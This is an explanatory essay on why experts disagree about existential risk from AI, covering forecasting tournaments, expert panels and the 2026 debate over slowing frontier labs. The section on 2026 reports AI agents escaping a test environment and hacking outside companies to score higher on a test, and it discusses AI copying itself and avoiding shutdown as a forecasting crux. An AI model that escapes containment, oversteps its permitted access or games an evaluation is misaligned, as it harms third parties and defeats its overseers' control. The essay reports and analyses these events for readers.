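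Altman had called superintelligence perhaps the greatest threat to humanity, while Narayanan doubted that the concept was useful, yet both could support continued development with safeguards. They disagree partly about speed. Slow adoption gives people time to find and fix problems, but it protects less against a system that causes harm inside the laboratory or escapes from it.

### The critics who put present harms first

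The pause letter also angered researchers who had spent years documenting biased software, mass surveillance and the poor treatment of people who label data. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) sets out their case. These critics think that talk of extinction rests on exaggerated claims about what AI can do, and that people who warn of extinction seldom explain how it would happen. They say such talk draws money and attention away from people whom AI already harms, many of them poor or from minorities. They add that companies can gain from it, because it makes their products sound powerful and encourages officials to regulate imaginary systems instead of real ones. Some critics trace the concern to a group of ideologies that they link to eugenics.

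These critics fit none of the three camps. Many want much stricter regulation now, but because they worry about discrimination and corporate power, not extinction. Bristow and colleagues identify two disagreements between these critics and people who fear extinction. One is factual, over whether uncontrollable AI is possible in the foreseeable future. The other is about values. People who fear extinction tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while the critics give priority to people who are worst off today.

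Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms and found little evidence for it. They think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment boom and the growing fear. They note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. One co-author works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their evidence shows that politicians did not ignore present harms, but it can't show how much more attention those harms would have received without talk of extinction.

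Swoboda and colleagues also assess two other sceptical arguments. According to the first, AI is dangerous only because people are careless, greedy or malicious, so governments can deal with those failings and need not study AI takeovers. They reply that if those failings include every possible mistake, the argument applies to all technology and is no help in deciding what to do. They argue that somebody has to study AI takeovers to find out which mistakes matter.

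The other argument is that people would have many chances to stop a dangerous system. The psychologist Steven Pinker advised "don't build one". The neuroscientist Blake Richards and others argued that a superintelligence would need people to supply its electricity and chips, so it would have a reason to keep them alive until machines ran the whole economy. Swoboda and colleagues accept that people can intervene before anyone builds such a system, and describe the pause letter as an attempt to do so. They doubt that people could intervene afterwards, because a superintelligence could earn money, manipulate people and acquire resources. This reply relies heavily on defining superintelligence as better than people at almost everything. It doesn't rule out that a weaker system would try something similar first and fail, and that developers would notice.

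### Two clusters or many views

Bristow and colleagues argue that the division between "AI ethics" and "AI safety" is a caricature. People also disagree about issues such as open-source models, corporate power and the race between countries, and a person's view on one often doesn't predict their view on another. Bristow and colleagues fear that people who constantly hear about two hostile sides will join one.

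Experts vary in which AI risks concern them most. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their three greatest concerns for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24 risks. Only 26.8% chose weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. If the experts had picked at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a simpler pattern of two outlooks, "AI as controllable tool" and "AI as uncontrollable agent". The title's "p(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Among computer scientists, Yann LeCun puts it near zero and Roman Yampolskiy at 99%. Field emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning, and 111 (about 10%) responded, rating nine statements about AI. People who expected AI to remain a tool without goals of its own also tended to think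 that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn AI off. Others expected advanced AI to develop a drive to preserve itself, and thought researchers should worry about catastrophe.

Correlations between people's answers don't show that they form two separate groups, since opinions spread evenly along a single scale would also produce correlations. Many respondents also held mixed views. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If nearly everyone rated both statements, at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

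### Does ignorance explain scepticism?

Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from safety research, and found that those who knew less tended to be less concerned. Field suggested that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) later cited the survey as showing that differences in exposure partly explain the disagreement.

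Yampolskiy made a similar argument earlier, in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He listed ignorance of the literature among the causes of scepticism and said that most AI researchers are the "wrong experts", because building AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. He also pointed to their financial interest in believing that their work is safe. These are reasonable cautions, but if only safety researchers count as experts, an expert panel will be mostly people who chose the field because they were worried.

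Field's abstract overstates how many respondents were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence. According to the abstract, only 21% had heard of the idea, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. A table groups together the 63% who had either never heard of it or only heard of it, so at least 37% had heard of it, and probably many more.

The link with concern was also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of that correlation. Their average ratings are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests there were only seven of them, and most came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey. They gave the statement that risks are overstated an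 average of 1.6 out of 5, compared with 3.3 for academics. If they knew the concept well and familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion, the correlation for the whole sample would still be between −0.15 and −0.2.

Selection could explain the pattern just as well as ignorance does, because people who are already worried go into safety work and learn its vocabulary there. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that researchers who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher probabilities. That finding fits either explanation, since worry can also lead people to think about a subject.

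Experiments can separate the two better. Field gave respondents one of four short readings, three of them warnings about technology and one an ordinary news article, and found no clear effect on their opinions. This is slight evidence against ignorance as the main cause, but the readings were brief and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

Kestin and Soares surveyed 89 people before and after the Harvard event in March 2026, where Soares spoke. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Hearing the case can evidently persuade newcomers, at least immediately afterwards. But people's familiarity with the arguments had not predicted their estimates when they arrived, and it should have if exposure were the main source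 of concern. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about extinction and started with a median estimate of about 50%, so the results are weak evidence about sceptical researchers.

A better test would measure researchers' beliefs before they learned the arguments and again a year or two later. Zhang and colleagues showed that such a follow-up is possible by matching 49 researchers' answers from 2016 with their answers from 2019, but they compared forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive, not what people knew about its dangers.

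## Attempts to settle the AI dispute by argument and forecast, 2022 to 2026

From 2022, researchers brought together people who were worried about AI risk and people who were not, and gave them weeks or months to argue, which surveys do not allow. They then compared the participants' probability estimates from before and after. Most of this work came from the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit co-founded by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In earlier contests, Tetlock had identified superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts.

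### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. According to a post by the institute, there were 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in four stages. Everyone first made forecasts alone, then joined a team made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to engage with each other. Finally, each mixed team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

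Nobody can score a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster. The institute instead tried paying bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say, according to its summary, *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

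| By 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI in percentage points, but AI hardly stands out when their odds are compared as ratios. The experts' odds of extinction were about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war (0.55% against 0.074%). People who gave high figures for AI also tended to do so for nuclear weapons and biological risks. Much of the gap therefore seems to reflect how readily each group believes in any unprecedented disaster, and arguments about AI alone would do little to change that.

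Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially move either side, even the most active participants. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when the answer will come too late to hurt anyone's reputation. In support, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

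Disagreement can persist for reasons other than stubbornness. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two perfect reasoners cannot keep disagreeing if they start from the same beliefs and their current estimates are common knowledge between them. But real people start from different beliefs, and even perfect reasoners who did so could accept the same evidence and still disagree widely.

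The format may also have been an obstacle. Participants who commented on the announcement recalled that feedback in the written threads often took more than a week, and that teams consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One wondered whether strong team identities had made people tribal. That would fit the research on group polarization, since the teams spent a whole stage with their own group before they met the other. About half the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

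The experts were also an unusual sample. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a leading danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Estimates can depend heavily on the format of the question, too. When the institute asked members of the public for odds, such as "1 in 1,000", instead of percentages, their estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of about a million. An institute employee thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters much less, because most experts already held considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities.

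### Scoring the short-range forecasts

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a summary of that report, lists the probabilities they gave to what happened.

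| What AI achieved | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An observer who thought the two groups equally good judges of AI progress in 2022 could use this table to choose between them. Each of the four results is two to four times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters'. The same advances in language models drove all four, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result alone. If they were independent, they would favour the experts by a factor of about 65.

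The experts may have expected more change in every field, which helped their forecasts on AI but hurt those on climate technology. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

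Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts.

People's accuracy on short-range questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction or catastrophe, so the institute could not use it, as it had hoped, to judge whose long-range views to trust. The test was weak because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, where skill matters less. Skill at predicting the price of hydrogen may also be of little help in judging whether an advanced AI would resist being shut down.

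### Eight weeks with the other side

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more contact between them. It ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study in which opponents agree in advance on questions or tests, and published the results as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, formed two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The concerned group consisted of experts recommended by people in effective altruism and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

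For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. They forecast the chance of an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse that would keep the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years.

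The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8% in log-odds. Argument probably didn't cause all of this convergence. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

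The institute considered four explanations for the remaining gap. One was that participants had not tried hard enough or had misunderstood each other. The evidence counted moderately against this, because they had each put in 25 to 100 hours and could summarise the other side's arguments well.

Another possibility was that they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, the next few years would settle much of the dispute. The participants therefore searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their main belief. One of the best was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find that an AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Sceptics unmoved by theoretical arguments said a real demonstration would affect them. Concerned participants said several more years of progress without one would reassure them.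 Yet the institute expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5.

The two groups also had different cruxes. The concerned participants' best ones were mostly about alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and AI systems that do harm by seeking power. People constantly argue about AI's effect on the economy and its progress in many skills, but these were weak cruxes. This helps explain why a sceptic could be badly wrong about the mathematics olympiad and still see little reason to become more afraid.

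The institute found substantial support for the third explanation, that the two groups disagreed about the more distant future. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned, but they differed over what would follow. Asked when AI would have as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023, the median concerned participant said 2045 and the median sceptic said 2450. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond.

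Most of the gap disappeared when the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. If the sceptics had spread their 30% evenly over the thousand years, the risk before 2100 would be about 2.7%, more than 20 times their figure for an existential catastrophe by then. So they must have put most of the danger later, or in outcomes less severe than collapse. The groups' near-agreement therefore has limited practical use, because people who expect centuries of warning have less reason to stop anything now.

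Finally, the groups seemed to disagree about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the fact that more intelligent species have often wiped out less intelligent ones, as humans did to large mammals on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics distrusted as a guide to the future.

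Some sceptics still wanted governments to act. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes one who thought governments should respond the same way whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, because either figure was far too high. That participant could have supported the same rules as the concerned group without revising any forecast.

Opponents rarely convert each other in other fields either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) reports a survey of 29 scholars who had taken part in 13 such projects. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said nobody's had, and the rest said it was complicated. The usual result was a better understanding of when each theory holds. The survey included only people who had finished their projects, so it probably makes the method look better than it is. It also mostly concerns disputes that opponents could test with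 a joint experiment, which isn't possible for claims about the year 2100.

### Why a good crux closes so little of the gap

The 5% figure disappointed the institute, but there is a mathematical reason to expect something like it. A person's present belief has to equal the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. For a crux with two possible answers, that means:

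present risk = (chance of yes × risk if yes) + (chance of no × risk if no)

Someone who expected to be more worried on average after hearing the answer ought to be more worried already.

Suppose a worried expert puts the risk at 20% and a sceptic puts it at 1%. Both think there is a 40% chance that a tester will find dangerous abilities by 2030.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average |
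|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 40% | 32% | 12% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 40% | 2.2% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Gap in points | | 29.8 | 11.8 | 19 |

The answer would matter a great deal to both of them. A finding would double the sceptic's estimate, and the absence of one would cut it by four-fifths. But the gap between the two estimates would widen in one case and narrow in the other, and on average it would stay at 19 points. The average gap stays the same for any crux to which both sides give the same probability, unless one answer would leave the sceptic more worried than the expert, in which case it grows.

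A crux can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two sides disagree about how it will turn out, for example if the expert thinks the finding is 70% likely and the sceptic thinks 10%.

| | Chance of the finding | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried expert | 70% | 23% | 13% | 20% |
| Sceptic | 10% | 5.5% | 0.5% | 1% |
| Gap in points | | 17.5 | 12.5 | |

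Now the gap shrinks whatever happens, because one of them will be surprised. Each expects it to shrink by the difference between their two probabilities multiplied by how much the other's estimate depends on the answer. The worried expert expects a reduction of 0.6 × 5, or 3 points, and the sceptic expects 0.6 × 10, or 6 points.

The Forecasting Research Institute's "value of information" measures how much one person can expect to learn from a question. In an example on the institute's code page, a person puts the chance of AI doom at 3% whether or not a deadly cyberattack happens before 2030, so the question has no value to them. In the 2023 study, at least half of each group had a question worth at least 5% to 10% as much as knowing for certain whether the catastrophe would happen. The institute illustrates this with a concerned participant who starts at 25% and whose crux is an event with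 a 20% chance of happening. Their estimate would fall to 6.2% if it happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. A sceptic starts at 1% and has a crux that is also 20% likely. Their estimate would rise to 3.37% if it happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't.

The standard formula for information measures the expected fall in a person's uncertainty as a share of the total. It gives 5.2% for the concerned participant and 9.3% for the sceptic, which matches the institute's range. Their average later estimates are still 25% and 1%, so the expected gap between them remains 24 points even though each has an unusually informative question.

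The institute uses a separate measure, "value of discrimination", for how much closer the answer to a question should bring two people's estimates. The crux about dangerous abilities scored 1.2 points. Two people would get about this score if their probabilities for the finding differed by 20 points and the answer changed each person's estimate of the risk by 6 points. To close the whole gap of nearly 23 points, they would have to make almost opposite predictions about 2030 and be prepared to change their minds completely.

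The two sides seldom made very different short-range predictions. In the 2022 tournament, the people most and least worried about AI showed "surprisingly high levels of agreement" on 45 shorter-range questions. Both groups had similar expectations for the next few years, so neither could count on those years to prove the other wrong. That holds only on average, though, and a result that surprised both sides could still change their views a great deal.

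### What the podcast guests disagreed about

The adversarial collaboration took 22 people months of work. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, instead looked for the sources of disagreement in existing conversations. They used 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast released between 2018 and March 2026. The podcast is an interview programme popular with technologists.

Language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI and the premises behind them. Two models did each task separately, and a third checked their work against the source and decided the final version. The models labelled every premise as a current fact, a forecast, a causal claim, a definition or a value, and added unstated premises that an argument needed. They then paired optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and looked for the claims on which each pair conflicted. A disagreement counted as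 a "root" if it would remain after the others were resolved.

On existential risk, 87 conclusions were optimistic and 106 were pessimistic. About 40% of the root disagreements were over causes, 26% over forecasts, 19% over current facts, and only 11% over values. About 85% were therefore factual in the sense used so far, which includes disagreements over causes and forecasts.

One comparison examined the views of LeCun and Yampolskiy, computer scientists at opposite ends of the p(doom) range. Both treated extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about whether AI would improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace, whether a world full of well-behaved AI systems could recover from one that went wrong, and whether the history of inventing countermeasures applied to a failure that allows no second attempt. Four of their other disagreements depended on how fast AI would improve.

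When guests discussed AI companions, however, about a third of their disagreements were about values, because people who accepted that a chatbot makes users less lonely could still deny that this counts as human connection. The sample was small, but it suggests that the method can detect disagreements about values when they exist.

One host chose all the guests, and people who want to discuss discrimination or low pay for data workers may rarely appear on such a programme. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, so the models usually reported the speakers correctly, but they may still have sorted the disagreements into the wrong categories. The reasons people give on a podcast may also differ from the ones that first convinced them.

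The choice of subject also matters, because the study compared conclusions about how AI will affect people, and a dispute over the size of a danger will naturally be mostly factual. Two guests who agree that extinction would be terrible may still differ over how many present lives they would risk to prevent it, or whether a company may take that risk on everyone's behalf. Those differences would appear more often if the question were whether to stop building AI. Koçak and colleagues note that the 2023 collaboration also pointed to causes and forecasts instead of moral conflict, but it too asked mainly for probabilities.

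If most of the disagreement is factual, evidence should in principle be able to reduce it. But as the crux arithmetic shows, this may take a long time, because the relevant facts concern systems that nobody has built.

### One hour at Harvard

The Harvard book event of March 2026 had a large effect on its audience compared with those months of argument. It consisted of a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares, about 35 minutes of conversation in which Greg Kestin raised objections, and 13 minutes of questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from the 40% to 60% range before the event to the 60% to 80% range afterwards.

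The rise in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates how much the audience's answers changed. People chose from seven broad ranges, so a few people moving to the next range could shift the median by a whole range. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience gave the same answer both times. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the question did not measure the chance of disaster with regulation in place.

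The change depended on how much people had already heard.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | +3 |
| Self-described expert | 10 | −4 |

The experts' figure rests on two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be chance. The general pattern fits the research on group discussion, because arguments move people most when they are new. It may also explain why the tournament and the collaboration achieved so little, since their participants had mostly heard the main arguments already or heard them in the first weeks.

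The event had no control group. Some people might have changed their answers after an hour's conversation about any topic, or after a main talk by a critic. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience may have felt pressured to report more worry after a talk that argued for it, though the poll was anonymous. They surveyed people immediately afterwards, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted. A better design would randomly invite people to this event or a different lecture, then survey both groups again months later.

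### The panels of 2025 and 2026

One-off events can't show whether experience is changing people's minds, so in 2025 the institute began a three-year survey that puts questions about AI to the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Introducing LEAP* announced the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel that November. A reader then pointed out that the launch report had mishandled a question that asked people to predict what the panel would later conclude, rather than to state their own beliefs. The institute corrected the mistake.

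The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on an April and May 2026 survey wave that repeated a question from the previous summer. Respondents predicted how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is the technology of a decade, such as credit cards, 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity, and 9 is the technology of a millennium, such as farming. These are the averages for people who answered both times.

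| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

The gap between experts and superforecasters halved in nine months, mainly because the superforecasters changed their forecasts. No tournament or structured debate had produced anything similar. The survey can't prove why they changed, but AI had kept improving faster than they expected, and many of them habitually learn from missed forecasts. The public's views barely changed, so the gap between the public and the experts grew.

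Superforecasters had even come to expect slightly faster progress than the experts did. They expected AI to complete software tasks that take a person eight hours, with 80% reliability, by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. Both groups may still have been too cautious, because their median forecasts for the end of 2026 were about three and a half hours, and METR measured a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at just over three hours during the survey.

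Most of them expected much more general abilities to take longer. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists, defined as a system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. If the panel did agree, the median expert expected this to happen in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

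People who agree that AI will matter more may still disagree about whether it is dangerous. In the same wave, 70% of superforecasters and 58% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42% of the public.

The next wave, in May and June, was about harm. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the institute reports that both experts and superforecasters thought a major harmful event driven by AI was more likely than not by 2050, but considered a catastrophe far less likely. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the experts' probabilities of a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

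The tournament's experts had given 12% for a similar catastrophe by 2100. They were different people, and the tournament had drawn heavily on effective altruists, so the comparison does not show that experts had become less worried. It is better evidence that an "expert estimate" depends on which experts one asks.

Estimates also depend on how catastrophe is defined. On average, the 272 experts on the MIT panel gave each of 18 risks, out of 24, a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, they rated the risks anonymously over three rounds and saw one another's reasoning between rounds. Their estimates for those 18 risks are each more than 30 times the other panel's 0.3%. But MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* counts a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic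 norms as a catastrophe, while the other panel's threshold was the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, so accurate news reports on the two panels could leave readers with opposite impressions.

The institute now also collects forecasts from AI models. In September 2026, the median forecast of four leading models for an AI catastrophe was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The figures for 2050 and 2100 were more than double the human experts'. When the models assumed faster progress than they expected, their forecast for 2030 was only 1.4 times as high, which fits the earlier finding that progress in AI's abilities is a weak crux.

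An AI model had equalled superforecasters on the institute's short-range test that July, but that result does not show that the models would be neutral judges of long-range risk. The 2022 tournament found no link between short-range accuracy and long-range views of risk in people, and nobody has shown one in machines. The models also learned from text written by both camps. Finding cruxes requires conditional forecasts ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), which *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists as an unsolved problem.

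AI researchers' policy preferences may have changed more than their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. In 2023, 35% of AI researchers said slower progress would make them most optimistic about the future. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

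The 2023 crux about dangerous abilities remains the most direct test of whether events can persuade the sceptics. The question runs until 2030, and the incidents of 2026 are clearly relevant to it, but nobody seems to have issued a formal ruling or asked the 11 sceptics again. The superforecasters on the new panel are a poor substitute because they answered different questions and never said in advance what would change their minds. Many of the tournament's remaining questions will also resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

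## AI risk in 2026: incidents, staff petitions and elections

Until 2026, most people campaigning to slow AI development worked outside the companies doing it. That summer, employees and then chief executives of the leading laboratories began to ask for ways to slow down, and some laboratories paused part of their work.

### The summer incident

Anthropic spoke out first, on 4 June. It said that its model Claude was writing about 80% of the company's code and that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development, Semafor reported. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors, each faster than the last.

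On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had got out of a closed test environment and onto the internet. They hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. One was Hugging Face, where developers share AI models and code. Hugging Face had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Anthropic's models had also got into real computer systems during testing, and the two companies disclosed their incidents about a week apart (Fortune (2026)).

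Axios describes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a leading proponent of acceleration. Altman called this the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said OpenAI had paused some training because of it. He then said on a podcast that developers might have to pace their work to give society time to prepare. He had been calling superhuman AI a threat to humanity since 2015, so the incident seems to have changed his view of how to respond to the danger more than his belief in it.

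Politicians reacted too. On 4 August the Democratic congressman Gottheimer (2026) called for mandatory rules in a press statement, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*. A month later the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called the incidents "a warning shot to us all" in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). These lawmakers already favoured regulation, so their statements don't show that the incidents changed their minds.

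### A request for brakes

On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. A policy analyst who had talked to many of the signatories told Nolan that "they don't want a pause". People who wanted an immediate slowdown could still have signed the statement, as could people who expected never to need one.

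The public list had 1,134 names when a GitHub user saved a copy on the day of publication (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*).

| Employer | Signatures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

The petition passed 1,300 signatures within a week. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI plan in 2025 before joining OpenAI, also signed. But almost half the signatories worked at Anthropic, which has always presented itself as the cautious company, and some were recruiters and salespeople. About a quarter were anonymous. The petition also doesn't count people who read it and decided not to sign, so it can't show what share of the staff agreed.

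The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory would rather race even if it knew that all the others were slowing down, so only penalties could stop it. If each would rather slow down as long as the others did, the laboratories are in an assurance game and mainly need a way to check on one another. The signatories' request for tools makes most sense in that case. It is uncertain whether their employers have these preferences, since a company that intended to cheat would also say it would slow down if everyone else did.

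### Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had signed the July statement, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and left the industry. He had worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were racing to be first because they trusted no one else to be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called the companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure it was under, not fake.

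Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but Coxon's drew more than 115 million views within about a day. Lichtenberg asks why it spread when so many others had not (*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, 2026). The summer's incidents probably made people readier to listen. Coxon had also given up money to leave. He told Axios that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That is good evidence that he was sincere, though it has no bearing on whether he was right.

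His former colleagues also backed him in public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Samuel Marks, another team leader there, wrote that the more senior employees were more concerned. Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% that the typical AI researcher gave in 2022 for a disaster through loss of control. But the 2022 question set no deadline, so Hubinger was considerably more worried than the typical researcher, despite the similar figures.

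In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons for his change of mind. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, in the OpenAI incident, a swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task. He conceded that the incident was easy to dismiss because nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that misbehaved as badly could take over much of the internet.

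Amodei also explained why he had not supported the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023. Models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently on their own, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. By 2026 they had plenty to study, and he thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. He has changed his view of how much a delay would help, without necessarily changing his estimate of the danger.

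Altman and Elon Musk quickly said they agreed with Amodei, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown*. Altman had already raised the idea of a joint voluntary pause with his staff. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI was so short of computing power at the time that it had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. This shortage may have given OpenAI a reason besides safety to do less training.

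### How much the companies slowed down

| When | Company | What it held back |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | some training, after the incident |
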